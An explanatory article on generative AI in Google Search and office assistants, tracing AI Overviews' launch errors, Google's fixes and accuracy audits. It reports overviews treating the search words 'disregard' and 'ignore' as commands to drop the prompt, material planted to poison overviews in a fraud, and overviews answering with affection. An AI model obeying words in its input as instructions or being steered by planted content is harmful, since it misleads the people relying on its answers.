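# Generative AI in Google Search and office software: accuracy, user reliance and the providers' responses

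## How generated answers entered search pages and office documents

Generative AI is software that produces text, images or other material after training on many existing examples. Since 2023 Google and Microsoft have built it into products people already used every day. On Google Search it writes a short answer above the list of web pages. In word processors, email programs and spreadsheets it drafts, summarises, edits and calculates. The text comes from a large language model, a program that learns statistical patterns from a large body of writing and composes its replies a few characters at a time. Google calls its models Gemini and uses the same name for a separate chatbot app and for the assistants in its office suite, Google Workspace. Microsoft calls its assistants Copilot.

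Generated text is convenient and often right, but it can also be wrong while sounding fluent and confident. The person reading it may have opened the program only to look up a train time or answer an email. Much of the argument over these features is about how often the text is wrong and how many readers check it.

### The products and their dates

Google's blog post *Supercharging Search with generative AI* introduced the Search Generative Experience (SGE) as a trial in May 2023. People had to sign up through Search Labs, the company's page for early experiments, and SGE was initially available only in English in the United States. The post's example was a question about whether Bryce Canyon or Arches would better suit a family with a dog and children under three. Someone would normally run several searches and combine the results, but SGE returned one "snapshot" with links, and suggested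 follow-up questions underneath.

Google replaced the trial with AI Overviews, which it began rolling out to users in the United States on May 14, 2024, according to TechTarget. An AI Overview is a generated summary, with links to sources, that appears above the ordinary results for some searches without users having to sign up. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026) reports that the feature expanded to seven countries in 2024 and 229 by 2025.

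AI Mode is a conversational form of Search in which Gemini writes the whole reply and the user can ask follow-up questions. PPC Land reports that it first appeared in March 2025 as an experiment for paying subscribers. Google opened it to everyone in the United States on May 20, 2025, and extended it to more than 40 countries in October. In May 2026, the company combined AI Overviews and AI Mode into one flow. According to Google's *100 things we announced at I/O 2026* (2026), a list from its annual developer conference, a user who asks a follow-up question on a results page with an overview is taken into AI Mode.

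Generative AI came to office software on a similar timetable. Microsoft announced Microsoft 365 Copilot in March 2023 and began selling it to large organisations that November. Google started selling Duet AI, an assistant for Workspace, in August 2023 and renamed it Gemini in February 2024.

### How Google makes an AI Overview

Google's software decides which searches get an overview. Google's *AI Overviews and the AI Mode experiment in Search* (2025) gives two conditions for showing one. The generated text should add something beyond the ordinary results, and the system should have high confidence in its quality. Google tries to keep overviews away from highly sensitive, explicit or dangerous topics, and they may not appear for breaking news, where facts change quickly. The company also tries to withhold them from uncommon or nonsensical searches for which the web has little good material,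 a situation it calls a data void.

Google does not publish the thresholds. Outsiders can learn the activation rate, the share of searches for which an AI Overview appears, only by running searches and counting. Xu and colleagues did this and found a rate of 13.7% for trending American searches in spring 2026.

If a search qualifies, the software draws on the ranking systems that order the ordinary results and on the Knowledge Graph, Google's database of facts about people, places and things. A complicated question seldom matches a single page, so the software breaks it up. Nikola Todorovic, a director at Google Search, explained on a podcast covered by Search Engine Journal that this method, "query fan-out", splits one complex query into several smaller ones and runs them in parallel, and that the model then writes one answer from all the results. The Bryce Canyon question might become separate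 searches about dogs in each park, short walks and shade. As a result, an overview can draw on pages that do not appear in the list beneath it.

A customized Gemini model then writes the summary. The system uses retrieval-augmented generation, which means that it fetches documents first and the language model writes an answer from them. Retrieval gives the model fresh text to work from and the reader sources to check, whereas a model without it relies on patterns learned in training, which may be out of date. Google's older "featured snippets" took an extract from one web page. An overview combines several pages in newly written sentences, which can omit a condition or present a joke as advice. Google acknowledges that the system may misinterpret web content or miss its context.

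The last step is to attach links to pages that support the text. According to Xu and colleagues, the intention is that a reader can trace every claim to a specific source. The finished overview appears above the ordinary results, and Google's paid listings may appear above, alongside or below it. Google shows only part of a long overview until the reader presses "Show more". Generated text also comes with a short disclaimer that it may contain mistakes.

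AI Mode uses the same components but runs more searches for each question, answers many queries for which no overview would appear, and keeps the context of earlier questions. Someone who has compared cats with dogs, for example, can then ask which lives longer without naming them again. Google also trained its model with reinforcement learning, a method that adjusts a model towards outputs that earn a higher score. Statements earned higher scores if they were more likely to be accurate and the fetched material supported them. When confidence is low, AI Mode is meant to show a list of links instead.

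The wording of a question changes the answer, a limitation that Google lists and that matters to anyone who tests these systems. A user who asks why an iguana is a good pet may get a different answer from one who asks why it isn't. AI Mode and an AI Overview will probably give different answers, with different links, to the same query.

### How an office assistant works

An in-document assistant is a generative AI feature inside office software. *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (2025), from Britain's Department for Business and Trade, describes Microsoft 365 Copilot as a chatbot in the browser plus assistants embedded in programs such as Outlook, Teams, Word and Excel. The department gave it to 1,000 staff between October and December 2024.

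The user types a request, perhaps for a summary of a long email thread. The software gathers the file or message on the screen and, if the request needs more context, other emails, meeting records and documents. It can also draw on the internet. It sends the request and this material to the language model, which returns a draft, summary or formula inside the program. The user then keeps, changes or discards the result. This is also retrieval-augmented generation, using the organisation's own files alongside the web or instead of it.

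Copilot can use work content only if the person asking already has access to it, so two colleagues who type the same request may get different answers. This rule protects confidential files but does not filter out bad ones, so an abandoned draft in a shared folder is as available to Copilot as the final version.

Staff in the department's trial kept diaries of what they used Copilot for. The most common use was transcribing or summarising meetings, with 234 entries, followed by writing emails, with 167. Another 124 entries were simple questions of the sort that people otherwise type into a search engine, so the uses of office assistants and search engines partly overlap.

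Google's assistants work similarly. Docs Live, which the company announced in May 2026 for paying subscribers, turns spoken notes into a structured document and, with the user's permission, adds details from Gmail, Drive, Chat and the web. AI Inbox, a view in Gmail, drafts replies for the user to review.

Errors are harder to measure in office work than in search, mainly because office work is private. A researcher can run 50,000 searches, save every overview and open every link, but nobody outside an organisation can do that with its mail. Evidence about office assistants therefore comes largely from employers' own trials, from staff who keep diaries or let an evaluator watch them work, and from mistakes that surface in finished documents. Later readers of those documents may also have no sign that a model wrote any of the text, because an accepted draft goes out under the worker's name,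 whereas an overview stays on Google's page under Google's label.

### True, supported, both or neither

People call generated text "wrong" for several faults, which require different checks. An answer is accurate if its statements are true, and grounded if the pages or files it cites support them. A hallucination is content that a model presents as fact but that has no basis in its sources or in reality.

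Suppose someone searches for the Sunday closing time of Marsh Lane Baths, an invented swimming pool that closes at six. An overview that gives six o'clock and links to the current timetable is accurate and grounded. If the link leads instead to a list of ticket prices with no opening hours, the answer is still true but ungrounded, and a reader who clicks cannot confirm it. If the overview links to a timetable from three years ago and repeats the old closing time of eight, the answer is faithful to its source but wrong. If it gives half past nine, a time that appears on no page and was never the pool's closing time, the model has hallucinated.

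The same thing happens in offices. An assistant can faithfully record in the minutes a budget figure that the speaker got wrong.

Google's central assurance about AI Overviews, given in its May 2024 blog post *AI Overviews*, is that it built them to show only information backed up by top web results, because accuracy is paramount in Search. This design is sensible because good pages are mostly right, but an overview that matched its sources perfectly would still repeat any errors in an outdated or mistaken page.

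In its 2025 account, Google uses "hallucination" to mean inaccurate information that the system presents with confidence, and it treats misread web pages as a separate problem. The company says that overviews generally don't hallucinate in the ways other language-model products might. That statement could be true even if overviews made many errors of other kinds. Xu and colleagues regard it as a claim that outsiders can test.

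Reliance means accepting a generated answer or acting on it, which is not foolish in itself. Over-reliance means accepting a wrong answer when a check would have shown that it was wrong. A swimmer who believes "half past nine" has over-relied if the linked timetable plainly gives six. The three-year-old timetable is a harder case, because clicking the link would only have confirmed the mistake, and the swimmer would have needed to make a phone call or check a second page to catch it. On its undated help page, *Find information in faster & easier ways with AI Overviews*, Google advises people to check important information in more than one place, though it is unclear how many do so for a pool's opening hours.

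### Current scale and current models

Pichai (2026), Google's chief executive, said in his May 2026 speech *I/O 2026* that AI Overviews had more than 2.5 billion monthly active users and AI Mode had more than 1 billion. Fourteen months earlier, the company had reported "more than a billion" for AI Overviews. The Gemini chatbot app, which people have to seek out, had 900 million users in May and reached 1 billion by late October, according to Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026).

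Queries in AI Mode are about three times as long as traditional searches, according to Kanchwala's *'Google's AI Push Is Lifting Search'*, a report on the October results of Google's parent company, Alphabet.

The models behind AI Mode change every few months. AI Mode began in March 2025 on a custom version of Gemini 2.0, and Gemini 3.5 Flash became its default worldwide in May 2026. By mid-November, Google had made Gemini 4 Hydrogen available in AI Mode to all users and Gemini 4 Carbon to Pro subscribers, as Schwartz reported in *Google Drops Gemini Label From AI Mode Header* (2026). Google had also stopped showing the model's name at the top of the page, which made it harder for users to tell which model wrote a reply. Rajan Patel, an engineering vice president for Search, confirmed that the removal was intentional and said the company was thinking about how to bring an indicator back.

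Because the models change this quickly, a single error rate may not apply to later ones. Xu and colleagues collected their searches between March 13 and April 21, 2026, before both of AI Mode's later model changes that year. Newer models may well do better on the same searches, but researchers would have to rerun the searches to find out.

### Why default placement matters

Xu and colleagues consider AI Overviews the most widely and passively encountered use of generative AI, because people who search Google are shown generated answers without choosing to ask a chatbot. They warn that many readers may not realise that a machine wrote what they are reading. The user figures fit that description. In May 2026 overviews had nearly three times as many users as the Gemini app, although both are Google products that use the same family of models. Fortune (2026) took the gap as evidence of the power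 of Google's existing products to distribute new AI features.

The 2.5 billion figure is therefore a better measure of exposure than of preference. Pichai is more optimistic and points out that people who use the AI features search more. That may reflect satisfaction, but it may also reflect follow-up questions, which the new design encourages. A rise in searches alone does not show whether readers wanted the overview or scrolled past it.

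When Google introduced AI Mode in 2025, it said the product would not always get things right, so it was starting with an opt-in experiment. SGE had also been opt-in. People who sign up for an experiment know roughly what they are looking at and have some reason to be wary. But VentureBeat described the May 2026 redesign as removing the friction that had made users choose between a traditional results page and an AI one. Google classes Overviews as a core feature of Search, and users cannot turn them off. Users who want only links have to select the "Web" filter after making a search.

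Default placement works somewhat differently in offices, where an employer usually buys the licence and the assistant then appears in programs that staff have to use anyway. In the British department's trial, about 30% of the licences went to randomly selected employees and the rest to volunteers. But most of Copilot's output still follows a request, so the worker knows that a model produced it. Features such as AI Inbox make this less clear, because the draft reply is already there when the user opens the mail.

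## Google's 2023 search trial and the errors of the 2024 launch

Google tested generated answers on volunteers for a year before it showed them to everyone. Many of the faults that embarrassed the company in May 2024 had already appeared during the trial, and Google had described several of them in writing when the trial began.

### Who could join and what SGE would not answer

Google announced SGE on May 10, 2023, and admitted the first volunteers about two weeks later. Volunteers had to meet the country and language requirements, use Chrome on a computer or Google's phone app, and, until September, be adults. Google later opened the trial in other countries, including India and Singapore.

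*An overview of SGE* (Venkatachary, 2023) set out Google's rules for the trial. SGE was not to write answers on explicit or dangerous topics, or where the web had little reliable material. If a search suggested a risk of self-harm, the page would show a helpline at the top instead. Under a stricter standard that Google calls "Your Money or Your Life", SGE needed stronger support from reliable sources to answer questions about health, finance or civic information. Its health answers also carried a warning not to treat them as medical advice.

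Google also kept the tone of SGE's answers dry and trained it to avoid the first person and any suggestion of a personality. It did so because it had found that its models made more mistakes when it let them write fluidly, and that human evaluators trusted fluid, conversational answers more and caught fewer of the errors in them.

The clearest example of these rules in practice is a small test by the search marketer Eric Enge, described in Search Engine Land's *Test driving Google's Search Generative Experience*. Enge ran 30 queries that he had written earlier to push chatbots to their limits. Eleven produced only the ordinary results page, including a question about the best investment strategies for 2023, a request for an article outline on living with diabetes, three requests about Russia or the war in Ukraine, and a request for a joke about Jews. For three more, SGE began to generate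 an answer and then stopped. These were a question about whether Adolf Hitler was a great man, a request for jokes about men, and a request for jokes about women. Enge concluded that Google filtered queries both before the model started writing and while it was writing.

Enge found that SGE often withheld answers on medical and financial topics, but it was hard to predict when it would do so. It gave no outline on diabetes but answered a question about the best blood test for cancer. Search Engine Land's *Hands-on with Google’s new Search Generative Experience*, from the first day of access, likewise found generated answers for some health searches, including upper abdominal pain and when to go to the emergency room, but not for others.

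### What the early testers thought

Enge graded the 16 answers that SGE completed. Ten were fully accurate, two mostly accurate, two materially wrong and two badly wrong. Seven of the 16 left out something that Enge thought important. The answer to "what is a jaguar", for instance, did not deal with the word's two meanings, the animal and the car. The questions were deliberately awkward, and Enge, the only grader, warned readers not to treat the result as statistically significant, but it does show what sort of mistake to expect. An answer about Donald Trump's legal troubles appeared to rest on outdated information about who was president, although the Wikipedia page that SGE cited correctly recorded his defeat in 2020.

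Enge still judged the experience solid, and many other early testers liked it. 9to5Google (2024) recalled calling SGE "scarily sufficient" in 2023 because it often answered a question more efficiently than links could, and with pretty good accuracy. In *Google SGE*, the librarian Tessa Withorn got an accurate recipe for a Manhattan cocktail and a sensible answer on whether a heavily advertised mushroom coffee was good for the gut. Withorn found the answers relevant and said they saved a lot of reading through long articles and forums.

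Withorn also asked how to turn paint thinner into cherry soda, which an amateur chemist had done in a 45-minute video. SGE reduced the procedure to four steps "of questionable logic and safety" and linked to the video. It relied on the same Wikipedia pages, blogs and news sites that usually top the search results, and it answered a question about peer-reviewed research with articles about the studies instead of the studies. Withorn wondered why people who thought they had found the answer would look further.

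Another complaint was that SGE was slow. Ordinary results appeared at once, while SGE users waited at a box marked "Generating…", as Business2Community reported, citing The Verge. Tom's Hardware objected that SGE frequently copied sentences word for word from the pages it linked to. For "best CPU", SGE linked to three sites that were not on the first page of ordinary results, and one of them covered only MacBook processors. Danny Sullivan, who handled Google's public communication about search, answered complaints about missing credit by pointing out where the source links were, according to Search Engine Roundtable (2023). He added that SGE was an experiment and that feedback would help shape it.

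Some links took the reader straight to a highlighted passage on the source page, which made checking easy, but Singapore Management University's library warned in November 2023 that the passage might not support the answer. Android Police described early testers as impressed but unconvinced that SGE was ready for the public.

All these testers were journalists, marketers or librarians, who search as part of their work and notice bad sources more readily than most people. Later coverage has the same bias. ADM+S Centre's *Google AI Overview framing the future of search* (2026) describes a study of more than 600 English-language articles about AI Overviews, published over one year. Google wrote about convenience, journalists about misinformation and marketers about lost visibility. The researchers found that the experiences of everyday users were largely missing.

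### Young users, false premises and a smaller answer box

In September 2023, Google's *How we’re responsibly expanding access to generative AI in Search* reported particularly positive feedback from users aged 18 to 24, who liked searching in a conversational way and asking follow-up questions. It gave no figures and did not say how Google had collected the feedback. These users had signed up for the trial, so they were probably keener on the idea than others their age. Google cited the feedback when announcing that it was opening SGE to Americans aged 13 to 17, with stronger safeguards on subjects such as bullying and age-restricted substances.

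In the same post Google acknowledged that SGE could seem to confirm a false or offensive premise in a question, even when the pages it linked to were reliable. If someone asked why the Romans abandoned their colony in Brazil, for example, SGE might write as though the colony had existed, when a good answer would start by saying it had not. Google said it was rolling out an update to train the model to detect such questions better. It was also working on having a language model criticise and rewrite its own first drafts on sensitive topics.

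Testers then noticed that SGE was taking up less of the page. On October 7, the search consultant Glenn Gabe described an "SGE lite", a much smaller box with a large "Show more" button. Later that month another consultant, Lily Ray, wrote that SGE had gone from filling the screen for most queries to appearing only after a click or not at all. Search Engine Journal (2023) collected these reports and several possible reasons for the change. Ray had complained in July that the advice was "basically half wrong", Gabe thought Google would not release SGE unless it at least paid for itself, and a third marketer thought the company was trying to stop the page from jumping as it loaded. Google gave no explanation, so the change does not show that it considered the answers poor.

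An undated PiunikaWeb article describes a series of requests in Google's community forum from users who wanted to remove SGE but could find no way to turn it off. They objected that it took material from websites without sending readers to those sites, and that it had begun to appear for people who had never signed up. A product expert replied that the team was looking into it.

### The American release

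AI Overviews replaced the trial on May 14, 2024. Liz Reid, the head of Search, expected them to reach hundreds of millions of people by the following week and more than a billion by the end of the year, according to Search Engine Land's *Google rolls out AI Overviews in US with more countries coming soon*. Within days, users were posting screenshots of strange answers.

The two most famous errors began as jokes. One overview, drawing on a satirical comment on the discussion site Reddit, suggested using glue to make cheese stick to pizza. Another advised eating one rock a day. GZERO Media also cited overviews with the false claims that elephants have two feet and that dogs have played in the National Football League.

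An Associated Press reporter, whose article appeared in Newsday (2024), asked whether cats had been on the moon. The overview's answer was that astronauts had met and played with cats there, and that Neil Armstrong's "one small step" referred to a cat's step. Melanie Mitchell, an AI researcher at the Santa Fe Institute, asked how many Muslims had been president of the United States, and the answer named Barack Obama as one. It cited a chapter in an academic book that mentioned the claim only as a false theory. Venkatachary had described this kind of fault a year earlier: SGE sometimes found a suitable source but changed its meaning by misreading the language. Mitchell called the feature irresponsible and wanted Google to take it offline.

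The Associated Press also asked what to do about a snake bite, and Robert Espinoza, a biology professor at California State University, Northridge, found the overview "impressively thorough". But Axios' *Google's AI summaries cause headaches and spawn memes* (2024) lists dangerously incorrect advice on rattlesnake bites among the errors. Both reports could be right, since the system can write a different answer each time. Emily M. Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, was more worried about hard-to-notice mistakes in emergencies, because people who are stressed or in a hurry tend to take the first answer they see.

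Google first replied on May 24 that the vast majority of overviews provided high-quality information, that many of the bad examples came from uncommon queries, and that others were doctored or impossible to reproduce. According to GZERO Media, The Verge reported that Google was meanwhile removing embarrassing answers by hand as they appeared on social media.

### Reid's explanation

Reid gave a fuller account in Google's May 30 blog post, attributing the errors mostly to misread queries, misread web pages and subjects on which the web had little good material. In the same post, Google said that overviews show only information backed up by top web results.

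The rocks answer combined several of these problems. Practically nobody had searched for "How many rocks should I eat?" before the screenshots spread, and hardly any serious pages discuss the question. However, a maker of geological software had republished a satirical article about it on its website. The system found this article, one of the only pages on the subject, and summarised it faithfully. The question also contains a false premise, that a person should eat some rocks, and Google had said eight months earlier that it was addressing such premises.

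Reid blamed the glue answer on sarcastic or trolling posts on forums, which are often a good source of first-hand advice but sometimes a poor one. In what Reid called a small number of other cases, overviews misinterpreted the language of a web page, as with the book chapter on Obama.

Reid also complained of a "very large number" of faked screenshots. Reid wrote that Overviews about leaving dogs in cars, smoking while pregnant and depression had never appeared, and that anyone who saw such a screenshot should run the search to check. The Associated Press confirmed that people had made fakes and that a few had spread widely. Running the search is a weak test, however, because the answers vary between attempts and Google was deleting bad ones, so a genuine screenshot could easily fail it too.

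The post announced "more than a dozen technical improvements" and described some of them:

- Google built better detection of nonsensical queries, which should not get an overview, and limited the use of satire and humour.
- It limited the use of forum posts and other user-generated content where they could offer misleading advice.
- It restricted overviews for kinds of query where they had not proved helpful.
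- It refined the rules on when health searches get an overview. For hard news it already aimed to show none.

Reid gave two measures of how often overviews went wrong. The first was that Google's tests had found them "on par" in accuracy with featured snippets, the older extracts from single web pages. Reid did not publish either accuracy rate or describe the test queries, so a reader could not tell whether "on par" meant one error in ten or one in a thousand. Snippets can also repeat jokes. Proof News' *Lessons From Google's AI Mistakes* describes an overview that listed American presidents who had supposedly attended the University of Wisconsin–Madison. It relied on an alumni article, labelled as humour, about graduates who shared presidents' names. The overview credited Andrew Johnson, president in the 1860s, with 14 degrees, the earliest from 1947. It later disappeared, but a featured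 snippet remained.

Google also said it had found a content policy violation on fewer than one in every 7 million unique queries for which an overview appeared. That figure covers only content that is potentially harmful, obscene or otherwise against Google's rules, so it is not an error rate. The Obama falsehood broke those rules, according to the Associated Press, but another error that Axios reported, an overview with the wrong number of American presidents, probably did not. The figure also leaves out violations that Google did not find, and because it counts unique queries, it does not measure how many people saw a bad answer.

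Chirag Shah, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, disputed Reid's explanation in a second Associated Press article, also in Newsday (2024). Shah argued that finding good information and interpreting queries correctly is supposed to be Google's core business, so it was little comfort that the model had not invented the falsehoods. He thought such errors might even be worse than invented ones, because people had trusted Google's search for decades.

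### Fewer overviews

The same article reports a small test of the repairs. Before Reid's post, the Associated Press had asked Google which wild mushrooms to eat and shown the answer to Mary Catherine Aime, a professor of mycology at Purdue University. Aime found it mostly correct but missing information whose absence could be "sickening or even fatal". Its advice on puffballs emphasized looking for solid white flesh, which many potentially deadly lookalikes also have. The reporters repeated the search on May 31, after the repairs. The answer had changed, but Aime still called it problematic, partly because it compared chanterelles to seashells or flowers. One query cannot show whether health answers had improved in general, but the new restrictions had not stopped an overview from appearing for a question where a wrong answer could be fatal.

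BrightEdge, a company that sells search-marketing software and tracks results pages, found that the share of queries with an overview fell from 27% to 11%, as Android Authority reported in *Evidence suggests Google scaled back AI Overview search results* (2024). The fall began before the answers about glue and rocks became widely known, so they can't have started it. BrightEdge recorded a further drop to 7% during June, according to Search Engine Land's *Google AI Overviews only show for 7% of queries, a new low*, which is consistent with the restrictions Reid had announced. Another BrightEdge comparison, a fall from 84% to 15%, exaggerates the change because, as 9to5Google explained, the higher figure dates from the opt-in trial and includes answers that users had to open or request themselves.

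Google's cutback in overviews looks smaller in later data, because overviews now appear most often for questions, the kind of search that produced most of the embarrassing answers in 2024. In spring 2026, Xu and colleagues found that overviews appeared for 13.7% of searches overall, but for 64.7% of queries phrased as questions and 9.5% of all others. Their sample differs from BrightEdge's, so the totals are not directly comparable.

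### Which faults came back

Google dealt with individual bad answers quickly. It blocked the Obama falsehood within days and was similarly prompt with a later fault in which some users saw overviews that wrongly gave the year as 2024. The causes that Reid named have lasted longer. In December 2025, AARP, the American organisation for older people, asked Google about errors. AARP reported that a Google representative said that with billions of queries a day, "there are bound to be some oddities", which repeats a line from Reid's post almost word for word.

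By April 2025, AI Overviews had again presented a joke as fact. Five years earlier, the Welsh journalist Ben Black had written an April Fools' story for a community news site, claiming that Guinness World Records had recognised the town of Cwmbran for having the most roundabouts per square kilometre, as Silicon UK's *Google AI Presents April Fool’s Joke As True* recounts. Black labelled it as a prank the same afternoon, but a larger news site copied it and never took it down. He found the AI Overview in 2025, with an article from a driving website underneath that told the same story, according to the BBC's *'Google AI presented my April Fools' story as real news'*. The rocks article had also reached Google through a copy on an unrelated website. A filter that looks for humour sites or April Fools' labels will miss a joke once someone has republished it as news.

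Google's fix for its handling of forum content also seems to have been partial. Common Sense Media, an American children's media charity, found in its assessment *Google Search* that AI Overviews and AI Mode both treated forum and social media posts as equal in authority to medical institutions and peer-reviewed research.

Google's AI overviews also failed on queries for which there was little good material. In April 2025 users discovered that they could make up a saying, add the word "meaning" and get an explanation of it. "You can't lick a badger twice" supposedly meant that nobody can trick the same person twice. The software developer Simon Willison tried "A swan won't prevent a hurricane" and got an explanation about the limits of good intentions. These are sensible readings of unfamiliar phrases, and a person might have guessed much the same, but the overviews wrongly presented the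 phrases as established sayings. On one results page the overview explained a phrase while Google also reported no results for those exact words, according to Android Authority's *Hilarious gibberish or AI's fatal flaw?* (2025).

Some of these explanations cited a source. Straight Arrow News' *Users catch Google AI Overviews inventing fake facts* found that the overview for "milk the thunder" linked to an article that explained "steal someone's thunder" and "crying over spilt milk" but never mentioned the phrase. This error is harder to reconcile with Reid's statement that overviews generally do not make things up, because no page contained the false claim. Links also fail to support the text in searches that aren't nonsense. In a 2026 test for the New York Times, more than half of the accurate overviews cited pages that did not fully support them, the Miami Herald reported.

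Google replied that when a search is nonsensical or based on a false premise, its systems try to find the most relevant results from the limited material available, and that overviews sometimes appear to provide context. It repeated the comparison with featured snippets and said it had rolled out improvements to keep overviews from appearing in data voids. It had announced much the same fix in 2024, and the rule against showing overviews in data voids dates from the 2023 trial.

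In October 2026, Google still showed overviews for nonsense queries, though the text was more sensible. In *Google AI Overviews For No Search Results & Typos*, Schwartz (2026) describes typing random letters and getting an overview that said the message "might have been a typo or random keyboard input" and offered help. Schwartz had probably seen such replies for some time, and took them as a sign that Google wants to answer every query, even when there is no answer. A reply like this at least doesn't mislead anyone, so it is better than an invented proverb.

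Gaps in the web are more dangerous when someone deliberately fills them with false material. In *Man Used Poisoned Google AI Overviews to Trick Women*, Harrison Dupré (2026) reports that the FBI says an Oregon man used false material planted for AI Overviews to convince women that he was a professional football player. He and an accomplice allegedly took $1.3 million from dozens of victims. A woman who looked him up would have been following the usual advice to check a stranger's story against an independent source.

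A different kind of misreading appeared in May 2026, when people who searched for the word "disregard", presumably wanting its definition, got an overview that agreed to ignore the previous prompt and start fresh. Android Authority's *Google's AI Overviews are so confused* (2026) found that "ignore", "forget", "remember" and several other words had similar effects, and that adding "definition" did not help. Tom's Guide's *Don't search 'disregard'* (2026) added "dismiss" to the list. The likely cause is that a language model receives its instructions and the user's words together as text and has to distinguish between them, so it can mistake a single word such as "ignore" for a command. Search Engine World's *Google Search Trips Over the Word "Disregard"* reported that the dictionary entry was still on the page, but far down, below a large blank space. Google acknowledged that overviews were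 misinterpreting "some action-related queries" and promised a fix soon.

Mehta (2026) reported in *Google's AI Overviews are way too chatty and personal* that the fix had not arrived by June 15. By then, a Reddit user had searched for "you mean a lot to me", expecting an explanation of the phrase, and been told that the feeling was mutual. Mehta got similar results for the same search, and a mix of endearments and ordinary definitions for related searches. Common phrases were more likely than specific sayings or idioms to produce personal replies.

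In 2023 Google trained SGE not to write in the first person or show a personality, and warned that readers miss more errors in conversational text. But at the 2024 launch, one of the overviews that Axios described was written as if by a parent and included the children's favourite recipe. By June 2026 overviews could be more affectionate than chatbots. When Mehta typed the same sort of endearments into Gemini, ChatGPT and Claude, all three replied with polite thanks and no sign of affection, and the replies from ChatGPT and Claude included a reminder that they were only AIs.

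## How often AI Overviews are wrong or unsupported

The errors of 2024 show what kinds of mistakes AI Overviews make but not how often, because people share screenshots of the strangest answers. Measuring an error rate requires choosing the searches in advance and grading every answer by the same rule. Two groups published such audits in 2026. Oumi, an AI startup, asked Google factual questions with known answers and counted how many overviews got them right. Xu and colleagues ran popular searches and counted how many statements in the overviews the cited pages supported.

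### Questions with known answers

Oumi did its work at the request of the New York Times. It used SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 questions that OpenAI published in 2024 for testing language models. Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, explain that human annotators wrote short questions with a single answer that would not change over time. A second annotator answered each question independently, and OpenAI kept it only if the two answers matched. One question asks who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010. (It was Michio Sugeno.)

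The questions were designed to be hard. Annotators checked each one against answers from four OpenAI models and had to start again if every model got it right. GPT-4o later answered 38% of the questions correctly without web search. An AI Overview should do much better, because Google's system can look up the answers, and Wikipedia was a source for about 3,500 of the questions.

Oumi ran the questions in October 2025, when Google used Gemini 2 for the most complex ones, and again in February 2026, after Google switched to Gemini 3. Accuracy rose from 85% to 91%, according to The Star's *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?*, a reprint of the Times article.

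One of the wrong answers was about Bob Marley's home in Kingston, Jamaica. Google gave 1987 as the year it became a museum, but the museum opened on May 11, 1986, as a Jamaican newspaper reported the next day. The overview linked to a Facebook page with photographs and no opening date, a travel blog that was inexact about the date, and a Wikipedia article that gave both years. When asked when the cellist Yo-Yo Ma entered the Classical Music Hall of Fame, Google linked to the right website, which listed Ma among 165 inductees, but answered that there was no record of his induction. The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* adds a similar case, in which Google found the right tourism site for Goldsboro, North Carolina, but named the wrong river. Better sources might have prevented the Marley error, but in the other two cases the system had a good page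 and misread it.

### How Oumi graded the answers

*Oumi's Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy* (Webb, 2026) describes how Oumi automated its check of thousands of overviews. Software took a screenshot of each overview, converted it to text and collected the passages that its links pointed to. OpenAI's GPT-5 then compared the overview with SimpleQA's answer, and Oumi's own model, HallOumi++, compared each of the overview's claims with the cited passages.

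An overview counted as correct if it answered the question correctly, whatever else it contained. One that named the right award winner but gave the wrong birthplace would still be among the 91%. The support check, by contrast, covered every claim, including the birthplace.

The audit uses one AI system to grade another. This is a small concern for correctness, because comparing a short answer with a known one is easy. When Wei and colleagues read 300 verdicts from their own automatic grader, they disagreed with two. Judging whether a passage supports a claim is harder, and Oumi's published hand check covered only 25 accurate overviews. On these, HallOumi made no false positive judgements and about 3% false negative ones. Oumi sells tools for building models like HallOumi, so the audit also serves as advertising, though that does not make its numbers wrong.

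The support figures also cover far fewer overviews than the total number of searches. Oumi checked support only for overviews in which every link led to a specific passage that its software could find. There were 1,609 of these in February. Of these, 91% were correct, but only 39% were both correct and fully supported. About a third of the individual claims had no support in the cited passages.

The Times reported that the share of correct answers that were ungrounded rose from 37% with Gemini 2 to 56% with Gemini 3. According to Webb's breakdown, those are percentages of all overviews, not just the correct ones, for the 158 questions where Oumi could obtain usable overviews in both rounds. Among correct answers alone, the ungrounded share rose from about 42% to about 60%. The rise is too large to be due to chance, even with 158 questions, and the larger February sample gives a similar figure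 for Gemini 3, 57%.

It is less clear why grounding got worse while accuracy improved. Webb mentions that newer "thinking" models have been observed to hallucinate more. But Oumi could not see what text Google had given the model, and Webb acknowledges that it may have included other parts of the cited pages, or pages that the overview did not cite. In that case, some of the "hallucinations" had a source, but readers could not see it, so they would still have trouble checking the answer.

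### Google's objections

Ned Adriance, a Google spokesperson, said the study had "serious holes". He objected that SimpleQA contains incorrect information and that its questions are not what people search for.

OpenAI estimates that about 3% of the questions in SimpleQA are faulty, for example because reputable sources disagree or there is more than one right answer. If Google's answers to all of these were marked wrong, they would account for a third of its 9% error rate. Google prefers *SimpleQA Verified*, a version cleaned up by its own researchers (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025). They cut the set to 1,000 questions, removing near-duplicates (119 of the originals asked when various Colombian municipalities were founded), rebalancing the topics, and correcting or dropping questions with conflicting sources.

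Webb replies that the choice of version hardly matters, because Gemini models score within about three percentage points on the two. But the scores are close partly because Haas and colleagues deliberately made the set harder again after cleaning it. Gemini 2.5 Pro's score rose from 54.0 to 58.4 as they fixed the faulty questions and allowed a range for numerical answers, then fell to 55.6 when they removed questions that the leading models all got right. The faulty questions therefore did lower scores, but only by a few points, which is too little to explain most of the errors.

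Adriance's other objection is harder to answer, because SimpleQA consists of obscure questions that at least one model got wrong, and most people's searches are easier. But SimpleQA also leaves out questions whose answers change, which AI Overviews can get wrong too. In late 2025 Stephen Punwasi, a data analyst in Toronto, asked Google when the wrestler Hulk Hogan had died. Google answered in its overview that there were no credible reports of Hogan's death, directly above a newspaper headline about it. SimpleQA could not have included that question, because OpenAI only accepted questions answerable by the end of 2023. The error rate on real searches could be well below 9%, and probably is for simple lookups, but neither Oumi nor Google has shown what it is.

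Gemini 3 produced incorrect information 28% of the time in Google's published test of the model without search. The company said overviews are more accurate than that because they draw on search results first, and the 9% error rate Oumi found is consistent with this.

### Checking 98,020 claims against their sources

Xu and colleagues took their questions from Google Trends, Google's public record of popular or rising searches, to avoid using artificial ones. Every day for 40 days they collected trending American queries in 19 categories and ran each one in a fresh browser with no search history. The 55,393 searches produced 7,583 overviews. They saved the full text of each overview and the pages it cited.

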